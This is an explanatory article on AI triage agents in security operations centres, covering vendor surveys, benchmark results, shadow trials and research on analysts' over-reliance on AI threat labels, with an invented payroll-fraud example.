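# Over-reliance on AI threat labels in security operations, and the agent as a single point of failure

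## How security teams sort alerts, and what AI agents now do

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. Most of its work arrives as alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. The great majority turn out to have a harmless cause, such as an employee being on holiday or an administrator doing routine maintenance. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to close each alert or pass it on for investigation, a first decision that security staff call triage. In many organisations an AI system now makes this decision, or recommends one for a person to approve.

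Triage ends in a label, usually benign, uncertain or malicious. A false alarm (false positive) is harmless activity labelled malicious. It wastes time, but a person investigates it and tends to find the mistake quickly. A missed threat (false negative) is a real attack labelled benign. That label closes the alert, and the attack continues until something else reveals it.

### The path of one alert

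In an invented example, someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 2:10 a.m. from a country where her employer has no office. A rule in the company's sign-in system compares the location with those of her earlier sign-ins and raises an alert. The company's other detection tools include programs that watch laptops and servers for malicious behaviour and sensors that inspect network traffic.

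The alert goes to a central log platform called a SIEM (security information and event management). It collects records from across the organisation, links related ones and raises alerts of its own. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies whose platforms take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds or thousands of detection rules.

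A first-line analyst, also known as Tier 1 or L1, then picks the alert out of a queue. The analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling, whether she uses a VPN (a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country), whether she has used this device before, and what the account did after the sign-in. If the answers are reassuring, the analyst closes the alert with a note. Otherwise, the analyst escalates it to a second-line colleague, who investigates the incident in full. A third tier hunts for attacks that raised no alert and does the forensic work after a break-in. Organisations often pay an outside company to do first-line triage and escalate what it cannot close, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026).

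Closing an alert is nearly always correct. Intezer (2026), which sells AI triage software, analysed more than 25 million alerts from its customers and found that only about 2% of those raised for odd locations or impossible travel pointed to a real compromise. VPNs and mobile phones accounted for many of the others. An analyst who closed every such alert unread would be right about 98% of the time but would miss every attack. Across all kinds of alert, the share linked to real attacks can be even smaller. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where it was about 0.01% of daily alerts.

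### What a triage agent does differently

Since before AI agents, SOC teams have automated alert handling with fixed rules, sometimes called playbooks. These run a set sequence of steps, such as looking up the address, checking the device against a list, and closing the alert if both are familiar. A fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can read it to learn why an alert closed. But it works poorly in cases its writer did not foresee.

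Chat assistants came next. An analyst can paste in a log entry and ask what it means, or ask for a search query, but still runs the investigation. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, a company that sells triage agents, argues in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that such tools are therefore limited by human capacity and idle outside working hours. He points to UK firms, which in his company's survey had the highest rate of AI use and the lowest share of alerts investigated. His company competes with chat assistants, but the mechanism he describes is sound enough.

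A triage agent is an AI system that uses tools to gather evidence on an alert and then labels it. It may also close the alert or act on it. The agent chooses at least some of its steps as it works. Given the payroll clerk's alert, it might pull her sign-in history, see an unfamiliar device, and so search for what the device did next. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes in a product briefing how Dropzone's agent checks Google or Microsoft Exchange calendars for travel plans and questions the employee over Slack or Teams. The agent then writes a report of its findings and attaches the label.

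Because of this flexibility, two runs on the same alert can take different routes, and the agent's report covers only what it looked up. In Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a survey of 100 security leaders by another seller of agents, 84% said their current tools could not reach all of their log data. An agent that relies on those tools has the same gaps, and readers of its report may have no way to see them.

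Products also differ in how much they can do. Candon says that Dropzone's agent has read-only access to the customer's systems. Other teams let agents block network addresses or update lists of blocked ones. Many working agents also rely partly on fixed rules. Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of Strike48, told Infosecurity Magazine that most teams begin with a single agent and one long prompt, find that it cannot handle the whole triage process, and do better once they split the work into narrow jobs with fixed steps.

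### Why teams adopt agents

The main reason is that alerts take more time than analysts have. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours a day, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. A thorough investigation takes longer than ten minutes. Respondents to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* put it at about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45, and reported that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before anyone picks it up.

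So teams leave alerts unread, though the share is hard to pin down. Prophet's respondents reported an average of 28%. Dropzone's survey put the share never investigated or validated at 55%, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate everything. CIO Dive reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners in which organisations received 4,330 alerts a day and left 63% uninvestigated. Sellers of AI triage ran or paid for all three surveys, and a large backlog helps them sell. The 28% figure also omits alerts that never fire. SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs* describes an earlier Prophet survey of 282 security leaders in which 57% of companies said they suppress detection rules to reduce the workload.

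In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning it put customer data, uptime or the business at risk. Intezer estimates that a typical large enterprise has about 50 real threats a year among low-severity alerts that it probably never investigates. That estimate is questionable, because Intezer also says such alerts account for nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, which would imply roughly 5,000 confirmed incidents a year at one company. At the one-in-ten-thousand rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a company with 400,000 alerts a year would face about 40 true attacks in total, so Intezer is probably counting a good deal of minor malware.

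Without an agent, low-priority alerts usually go unread, so an agent that catches half the real threats among them is a gain. The gain is less clear for alerts that analysts used to read, because the agent's misses replace theirs. Even for alerts that would have gone unread, labelling can hide poor work. An unopened alert stays in the backlog, where a manager can count it, but one that the agent labels benign leaves the backlog and looks examined, even if the agent examined it poorly.

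### How many teams use agents, and how far they trust them

Strike48 ran a second, larger survey in 2026, of 534 security and IT leaders at organisations with 200 or more employees in the UK, Canada and the US. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that 74% had deployed agents in their SOC and 49% used them for several tasks. The magazine compares the 74% with 36% in May, but the May figure comes from the survey of 100 leaders and covers agents in production for a single use case. The apparent doubling in six months is therefore based on samples of different sizes, and perhaps on different questions.

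Most teams that use agents limit their autonomy. In the same survey, 30% of teams allowed their agents high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% had humans carry out the actions or approve them in advance. Strike48 also asked what respondents would require before trusting an agent to act alone. The most common answer, at 57%, was a record of accurate work on their own systems, followed by a log of each action the agent took and the data it relied on (53%), and limits that the software would enforce even if the agent ignored its instructions (46%). Some 44% wanted each agent confined to a precisely defined job, and 40% wanted a reliable way to undo its actions.

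Other sellers report lower adoption. Dropzone's November 2026 survey found that 39% of respondents were using AI in full production across tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. A quarter worried that incorrect AI investigations or actions would affect security outcomes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* covers an October report from Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, which found that 25% of teams were actively using agents for defence and another 20% were running closed pilots. Neither article gives the number of respondents, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

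The SANS Institute's surveys come closest to a neutral count, though they ask about AI in general, not agents. Crowley had 444 responses from people working in security operations. Of these, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's workflow, while the other 43% used them informally. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of 536 respondents were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year before. All 536 worked for organisations that were already implementing AI or planning to, which must raise the figure. SANS is also not fully independent of the market. It lists fourteen sponsors for the AI survey, including Google and Microsoft, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security.

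Together, the surveys are fairly strong evidence that most SOCs use AI in some form and that a minority let it act without a person's approval. The share running true triage agents could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

### Unchecked labels and dependence on one agent

A person in the loop protects the organisation only if that person checks the agent's work. Over-reliance means accepting an agent's labels more often than their accuracy justifies. An analyst who accepts nearly every label is therefore over-relying on a mediocre agent but not on a nearly perfect one. Causes of over-reliance include automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated verdict despite contrary evidence, and too little time to check the labels.

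Few teams can tell which case they are in. Bromiley found that only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, while 45% track the time and money it saves. About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times. In Bromiley's survey, 37% chose alert triage as an area where they would be confident in AI decisions without human involvement. Crowley worries particularly about the informal users, and describes the risk as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

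A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone defeats the whole system. In Bromiley's survey, 11% of those using AI called it mission-critical, which the question defined as meaning that a failure would have "massive impacts on security posture". Most SOCs have other ways to learn of an attack. Of Crowley's respondents, 77% act on reports from users and 63% on evidence from their own threat hunting, compared with 86% who act on endpoint alerts. An agent that closes alerts becomes a single point of failure for the attacks that none of those other routes would reveal in time.

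The invented case of the payroll clerk shows how unchecked labels bring that about. Her calendar still lists a trip she cancelled last week to the country the sign-in came from. The agent finds the entry and labels the sign-in benign, a mistake a tired analyst could also have made. The analyst on shift reads the summary and approves the label without opening the sign-in log, which clearly shows the unfamiliar device. Twenty minutes later the intruder sets the account to forward the clerk's mail to an outside address, and in the morning uses the account to change the bank details of forty employees. Both actions raise alerts. Each time, the agent retrieves its earlier report, treats the clerk as travelling and labels the alert benign, and an analyst approves. The company finds out on payday, when the forty employees don't receive their wages.

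Three alerts should have given the defenders three chances to catch the attack. Suppose one careful look misses an attack like this one time in ten. Three independent looks would all miss it one time in a thousand. If the second and third looks reuse the first conclusion, the chance of missing it stays at one in ten. Analysts also read one another's notes, so their misses were never fully independent and the real difference is smaller than a hundredfold. But an analyst who opens the sign-in log can still disagree with the note.

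## Measuring how accurate an agent's labels are before relying on them

The payroll intruder got through because nobody checked one wrong label. Before letting an agent close alerts, a security team can measure how often it mislabels them. Most published accuracy figures are little help because they combine two very different errors in one number.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 50 are real threats. Its base rate, the share of alerts that are real threats, is 0.5%. The team is considering an agent that catches 96% of threats and clears 98% of harmless alerts. Each month, this agent would catch 48 threats and miss 2. It would clear 9,751 of the 9,950 harmless alerts and raise false alarms on the other 199. In total, it would close 9,753 alerts and pass 247 to analysts.

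Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. This agent's accuracy is 98.0%, but a program that called every alert benign would score 99.5%. The table also includes a third invented agent, which rarely raises an alarm. It has the highest accuracy of the three but misses half the threats.

| Invented agent | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Alerts closed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
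| Catches 96%, clears 98% | 48 | 2 | 199 | 9,753 | 98.0% |
| Catches 50%, clears 99.9% | 25 | 25 | 10 | 9,965 | 99.7% |
| Calls everything benign | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10,000 | 99.5% |

A buyer should ask for three other figures: recall, which is the share of real threats caught; the number of false alarms, preferably per month; and the share of alerts passed on that are real, which is about one in five in the example.

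The last figure is the number of threats left among the closed alerts, and it is meaningful only against a baseline. Closing alerts at random would leave one threat in 200. The first agent leaves 2 in 9,753, or about one in 4,900, and the quiet agent leaves 25 in 9,965, or about one in 400. The quiet agent's seller could truthfully advertise that 99.7% of its closures are correct, but random closing would be correct 99.5% of the time.

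The seller should also explain how it counted uncertain labels. If it leaves them out of the accuracy figure, an agent can look very accurate by labeling every hard alert uncertain, and analysts still have to work through those alerts.

Radiant Security, which sells a triage agent, reports that the agent is 97% accurate for clients with a fully deployed instance, counting malicious and benign verdicts together. In the invented team, 97% accuracy would mean 300 wrong labels a month. The agent could raise 300 false alarms and miss no threats, or raise 250 false alarms and miss all 50 threats.

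### ALERT-BENCH: agents that have to find their own evidence

Some researchers do publish both kinds of error. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test built from the logs of a recorded four-day attack. The researchers replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts on both the attack and the routine activity around it. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for evidence before closing the alert or passing it on. The recording came with notes on which events belonged to the attack, so the correct labels did not depend on an analyst's opinion.

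The test set contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, using the same search tools and the same model for each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts caught (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then gives a label | 134 | 1 |
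| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own label | 110 | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 109 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes the majority label | 103 | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 67 | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest, did best. Its accuracy was 92.6%, yet it closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts.

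The transcripts show that the agents' biggest problem was how they interpreted empty searches. They tended to take an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, though it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that retrieved nothing.

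Asking an agent to check its own work made its labels less accurate. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong labels but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Four of the five approaches also retrieved fewer records, on average, before closing an alert than before escalating it.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA to avoid these faults. One agent investigates and proposes a label, a second challenges the label without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. It caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. It cost about 11 cents an alert, which would come to around $1,090 a month for the hypothetical team.

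The debate between agents probably explains less of this improvement than it seems to. On a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of the attack alerts, as many as the full system. The extra agents cut false alarms from 5 to 1. The investigator probably caught more because it was instructed to treat a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm and not to take an empty search as proof that an alert was benign. The choice of model also made a large difference. AIDA caught 5 of the 54 attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 50 with the similarly small Qwen3.5 9B.

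The test set has a serious weakness, though. Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample, so a fixed rule that escalated everything from those two would have beaten AIDA, catching 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. Nearly all of the attack alerts also record an attacker scanning a website for weaknesses, which is an early and noisy stage of an attack. AIDA missed all three alerts for another kind of scanning and one of the two for an attacker gaining administrator rights. The researchers had also tuned AIDA's instructions on other alerts from the same recording.

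AIDA's results on a second recording are somewhat reassuring. The recording covered a wider range of attack steps, including password cracking and data theft, and AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack alerts with 2 false alarms. ALERT-BENCH is good evidence of how agents fail, but it is a poor guide to how often they would fail in a particular SOC.

### SIABench and other tests

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Its benchmark, SIABench, includes 135 alerts that the intrusion-detection tools Snort and Suricata raised on public recordings of network traffic. Labels in the recordings show which connections were malicious. On the first set, of 50 real threats and 50 false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled 98 alerts correctly, and both of its errors were missed threats. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 threats but mistook four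 false alarms for threats.

The second set had 30 harmless alerts and only 5 real threats. All four models caught 4 of the 5 threats, including GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly called 16 of the 30 harmless alerts threats. Catching 4 of 5 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 38% to 96% (95% confidence interval). GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but that is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%, or roughly 370 false alarms a month for the invented team.

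SIABench was also an easier task because each agent received a file of network traffic containing the relevant evidence and did not have to work out what to look for. Most of the problems in ALERT-BENCH began with working that out.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a perfect triage score for an agent on six made-up alerts. Fixed rules caught three-quarters of the threats in the same test, but with so few alerts, that means they missed only one.

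*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Amazon Web Services evaluated its own agent. The researchers staged attacks in real cloud accounts, based on 129 patterns from past incidents, and added harmless activity designed to look suspicious. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. The researchers compare this with second-line analysts, who they say typically catch 85–90% of attacks. But that figure comes from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases, so it doesn't show that the agent would beat them.

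Elastic, which sells a SIEM, publishes a table of scores for newer models, last updated in November 2026. For alert analysis, it gives Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber 9 out of 10, Claude Fable 5 7, and GPT-5.4 Mini 5. These are grades for quality, not catch rates. Elastic explains that every model works on the same invented break-in, and that three of the 21 prompts cover alert analysis. Because the break-in is real within the scenario, a model that called everything malicious would reach the right verdict each time, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

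Elastic's grading method is still worth copying. Judges see each model's answer and a record of every search and lookup it made, but not which model it was. If the model skipped lookups it needed, its answer can score at most 6, even if it is correct. Elastic introduced this rule because some models gave a confident verdict on a suspicious file without checking it.

### Error rates from working SOCs

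Figures from live use are scarcer. Only a few of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed had evidence from production systems. Vendors publish more figures, but usually leave out the threats their products missed.

Stellar Cyber, for example, reported in 2026 on trials in which its system handled 138,475 alerts. The system closed 64% (about 88,600) as false positives, passed 15% to analysts as real threats and marked the rest as informational. The company calls the study independent and says that the AI and the analysts "almost always agree", but it does not give a missed-threat rate. If one in a thousand of the false-positive closures was wrong, the system missed about 89 threats. A high agreement rate would not necessarily reveal these errors, because an analyst who has seen the AI's verdict may agree with a mistake.

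*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on several thousand investigations from real SOCs, using analysts' original verdicts as the correct answers. Several of the researchers were employees of the security company Fluency. The reported false-positive rate was 29.8% for a single agent without tools, 24.9% for one with tools, and 14.2% for a team of specialised agents. However, the paper's definition of this rate is unclear. It covers alerts that the system wrongly labelled non-actionable, which sounds like missed threats, but everywhere else the researchers treat the figure as false alarms. They also name recall as one of their measures but don't report it in the results. A buyer who is quoted a false-positive rate should ask which alerts the seller counted in the numerator and which in the denominator.

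The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts using Dropzone's agent in simulated investigations were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. This supports giving analysts the tool, but the study did not measure the error rate of an agent that closes alerts by itself.

According to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), the market research company Gartner advises buyers to ask for results from organisations like their own, and to find out whether those results came from a trial or from sustained use. Buyers should also ask who decided the correct labels, and whether that person had already seen the agent's labels.

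### Why a good score may not carry over

Test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real queues do. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of alerts came from the attack, and 95% of those that AIDA passed on were real. At the same error rates, AIDA would pass on about 48 real threats and 117 false alarms for the invented team, so only 29% would be real. The Amazon agent's false-alarm rate would produce about 2,650 false alarms a month from 9,950 harmless alerts. That estimate is surely too high, because the harmless test cases were designed to look like attacks, but finding out by how much would require testing the agent on ordinary alerts.

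A benchmark also cannot contain an organisation's local knowledge. An administrator's late-night script may be approved maintenance at one company and a break-in at another. Tsegai and colleagues point out that some alerts remain ambiguous until the agent can see staff roles, approved maintenance and change records. In the payroll case, the agent did have local information, the clerk's calendar, but it was out of date, and a test on public data would not have found that.

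Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between types of alert. The Amazon agent cleared 83% of harmless alerts about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files, which the researchers attributed to limited logging from inside the company's virtual machines. These rates are approximate, because they imply about 100 false alarms in total, not the 85 reported. A team whose alerts were mostly about malicious files would get much worse results than the overall figure suggests.

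### Running a shadow trial

A shadow trial avoids these problems by testing the agent on the organisation's own alerts. The agent labels alerts as they arrive, but its labels go to a file that the analysts cannot open. The analysts label every alert as they normally would, and the team compares the two sets of labels afterwards.

The agent and the analysts have to label alerts without seeing each other's findings. If the agent can read tickets, it may find the analyst's verdict and repeat it, so it should label each alert on arrival or have no access to the analysts' notes. Analysts can be influenced in the same way. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked through eight real tickets at a university SOC, once by hand and once with an agent, alternating the order. The work by hand took about 16 minutes a ticket when it came first and about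 10 when it followed the agent's, because the person already knew the evidence. They measured time, not accuracy, and the tickets differed, but someone who has read the agent's findings is no longer making a separate judgement.

The team should keep the agent's model version, instructions and tools the same throughout the test. For each alert, it should record the alert type, the agent's label, the searches the agent ran and whether they returned anything. It should first look closely at alerts that were closed after only empty searches. Help Net Security suggests switching some suppressed detection rules back on for the test, since an agent might make their alerts practical to investigate.

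Next, the team has to establish which labels were right. Where the agent and the analyst disagree, a senior analyst should reinvestigate from the original logs without knowing who gave which label. The team should have a second reviewer for difficult cases, because even experts sometimes disagree. Amazon's security engineers agreed with one another on 94.2% of triage decisions.

The harder part is finding threats that both the agent and the analyst called benign. Checking a random sample does little to find them. Suppose the invented team re-investigates 300 closed alerts and finds no threats. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 98 threats among 9,753 closures, which is more than the month contained. It is better to wait several weeks, then trace every confirmed incident back to the alerts that preceded it, whether it was discovered through a user's report, a threat hunt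 or an outside warning. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that quick verdicts need stronger evidence. In that 2023 attack, intruders hid malicious code in a phone app that its maker had signed and distributed, so the app passed routine checks of its origin by both people and software.

The comparison also measures the analysts' accuracy, which gives a baseline for judging the agent's misses. If the agent catches 48 of the invented team's 50 threats, it does better than analysts who catch 44 but worse than analysts who catch all 50.

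A one-month trial is probably too short. Catching 48 of 50 threats is consistent with a true rate between 87% and 99%, so the agent could be missing anywhere from about one threat every two months to nearly seven a month. After three months at the same rate, with 144 of 150 caught, the range narrows to between 92% and 98%. Ndichu and colleagues cite a rate of one true attack in 10,000 alerts. At that rate, a team of the same size would see one real threat a month and need more than four years to see 50. It would have to replay alerts from its past incidents or use seeded tests, which are harmless simulated attacks put into the live alert queue to see whether the agent catches them.

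The team should then split the results by alert type. The table shows this split for the invented agent's month, using the same totals as before.

| Alert type (invented figures) | Alerts | Real threats | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 5,000 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 60 |
| Malware on a laptop or server | 2,500 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 50 |
| Unusual sign-in | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 29 |
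| Changed cloud settings | 500 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| All alerts | 10,000 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 199 |

The agent caught 96% of threats overall but only two of the four behind unusual sign-ins, the type of alert that began the payroll theft. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, so the trial doesn't show whether the agent is good or bad at catching them. Its perfect record on cloud settings also comes from too few threats to show that it is good at catching those. The team should keep analysts deciding both types of alert and continue the trial until it has more cases.

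The trial's result applies only to the version tested and to ordinary mistakes, not to attackers who try to deceive the agent. Once the agent is in use, the team has to keep checking its accuracy by regularly sampling the alerts it closes. The team also needs to run a new trial if the model changes, even in an upgrade, if the instructions change, or if a log source is lost. Elastic found a two-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but the next change may not be an improvement, or may not help with the alerts a particular team receives.

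## How analysts come to accept labels without checking

Most teams have a person approve at least some of the agent's labels and rely on that person to catch its mistakes. A shadow trial tests the agent but doesn't measure how often the reviewer catches those mistakes. Researchers have studied that question for much longer in cockpits and hospitals than in SOCs.

### Following wrong advice and overlooking what nobody flagged

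*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated systems and describes two related habits, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affects the decision itself and leads to errors of omission and commission when the aid is imperfect.

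*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit code, gives the standard definitions. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the aid did not flag. In the invented payroll case, the analyst who approved the benign label without opening the sign-in log made an error of commission. If the agent had closed the alert itself, and nobody had looked at the clerk's account because it wasn't in the queue, that would have been an error of omission. So a wrong benign label can cause either error, depending on whether a person still sees the alert. Omissions are harder to study afterwards because no ticket links an analyst to the wrong verdict.

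People can sometimes tell when an aid is wrong, but often not reliably. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment outside security in which participants answered 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence. With one form of help, they adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, so accepting its suggestions that often was a poor strategy.

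### Why workload and long reliable service make it worse

Checking a label takes time from the next alert, so an analyst with a long queue always has a reason to skip the check. Skipping it does no harm when the label is right, and a good agent's labels nearly always are. Suppose an analyst in the invented team reviews 50 of the agent's closures each shift. The agent wrongly closes about one alert in 4,900, so the analyst would see a wrong closure once in 98 shifts, or roughly every five months. An analyst who stopped checking on 1 January would probably have the same record at the end of February as a colleague who opened every log.

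Practitioners expect analysts to check less over time. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. The interviewees rated five risks of using language models. In almost all the interviews, they rated over-reliance highest, above hallucination (made-up output), mainly because it leads to missed threats. One SOC manager predicted that once a model had worked well for a while, people would skip a review because that was easier: "And then they skip it again and again." A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

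Reported reasons analysts accept AI threat labels without checking them include time pressure and fatigue. Analysts with little expertise also trust the suggestions more than senior staff do, and constant use weakens the ability to check independently. One engineer pointed out that a model's explanation can be coherent and still wrong. People also feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

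These interviews are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often it happens. Thurner and colleagues supplied the list of five risks, which already included over-reliance, and the manager was describing a fear about the future. The researchers also warn that interviewees may have overstated how carefully they check, in which case the problem would be larger than they admitted.

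Even people who are trying to check are worse at spotting things they seldom see. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 33 students handled emails, some with malware attached. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the student's group. The rarer the attacks were, the harder the students found them to spot. The relation was closer to logarithmic than linear, so performance fell most steeply at the rare end. Each student handled 300 emails, so those in the 1% group saw only three attacks. The experiment was small, and the students were not security professionals.

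Even so, 1% is high for a SOC, and someone reviewing the invented team's closed alerts would see real threats far less often. If the effect carries over, a more accurate agent makes its reviewers' job harder, because they are least prepared to notice its few remaining mistakes.

### A trial that gave analysts wrong labels on purpose

Very few controlled experiments give security staff wrong AI labels. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how such signals affect analysts' escalation decisions, and Thurner and colleagues list an experiment of this kind as future work. The most useful existing experiment comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested.

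Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's label and a short explanation for each email. The agent had labeled all of these emails correctly, so Bono added two errors to each queue by labeling one real threat benign and one harmless email malicious, with explanations that fitted the emails' contents. Bono told the analysts that about 80% of the agent's malicious labels and 95% of its benign labels were correct, which was true of the queues they received.

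The table gives the share of analysts whose answer matched the agent's label. The unaided group never saw the labels, so its column shows how often analysts reach the same answer on their own.

| Email | Agent's label | Same answer, label seen | Same answer, label not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Benign (right) | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
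| Real threat | Benign (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

The malicious labels made little difference, and neither of those two gaps is statistically significant. Analysts who saw the labels spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the unaided group. Bono reasonably concludes that they were not accepting the agent's malicious verdicts without checking. The benign labels had a much larger effect. Analysts called a real threat harmless 46% of the time when the agent had labelled it benign, compared with 17% when they judged it alone.

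Analysts shown a benign label seem to have demanded stronger evidence before contradicting the agent, rather than lost the ability to recognise a threat. The label made them more likely to call an email harmless, by 21 percentage points when the label was right and 29 when it was wrong, but they could still tell threats from harmless mail about as well as before.

The trial has several weaknesses. Each analyst saw one false benign label, so the main result compares about 26 misses among 56 analysts with 9 among 52. The analysts who saw labels also received their emails in a different order, with the five labelled malicious before the twenty labelled benign, so some of the effect could come from working through a long run of harmless mail. A third group of 59 had the same order but no labels and could have shown whether the order mattered, but Bono left it out when comparing the two kinds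 of mistake. The trial was also a single session, so the analysts had not grown complacent over months of good service from the agent, and they all knew that one benign label in twenty was wrong. Bono picked the emails for the false benign labels from threats that the agent had detected. Emails that an agent really misses may be better disguised, so more people may miss them too.

Bono uses the result to argue that the agent should close the emails it labels benign, since analysts tend to agree with those labels anyway. But the same figures suggest that this would reduce protection, because analysts who saw a false benign label still overturned it 54% of the time. Analysts who reviewed only the four threats labelled malicious would catch about 3.5 of the five in a queue, or 70%. If they also reviewed the emails labelled benign, they would catch about 4.1, or 81%, but they would have to read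 twenty more emails and would raise two or three more false alarms. The extra protection may or may not justify that.

### What happened to 108 tickets at a university

The research group that timed eight tickets by hand and with an agent has since published a much longer study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). It covers 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as first-line analysts. The researchers built an agent called the Companion, which runs on a small model inside the university's network, gathers evidence with read-only tools and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six of the SOC's more experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets between the end of April and the end of July 2026. The analysts chose which tickets to bring to it, and the researchers had told them to treat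 its output as decision support.

The analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text in their closing reports on 98 tickets (91%), and on 35 of those they copied it essentially word for word. They kept its verdict less often, on 72 tickets (67%). That 67% is an average over very different cases, and the published counts are detailed enough to separate them.

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
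|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Banstola and colleagues take the study as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant, and they have a reasonable case. Analysts attached their own screenshots to 51 tickets, so they were often looking things up for themselves. On 12 tickets they supplied details that the Companion's tools had failed to find, such as who owned a device. One analyst caught an invented web address in a draft by asking the Companion where it had come from. There were seven outright conflicts, in which the Companion drafted a verdict of malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one, the Companion was clearly wrong, because it reported that a known piece of malware was on the computer when the alert had mentioned it only as background reading. The researchers regard the other six as judgement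 calls. In four of those, the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

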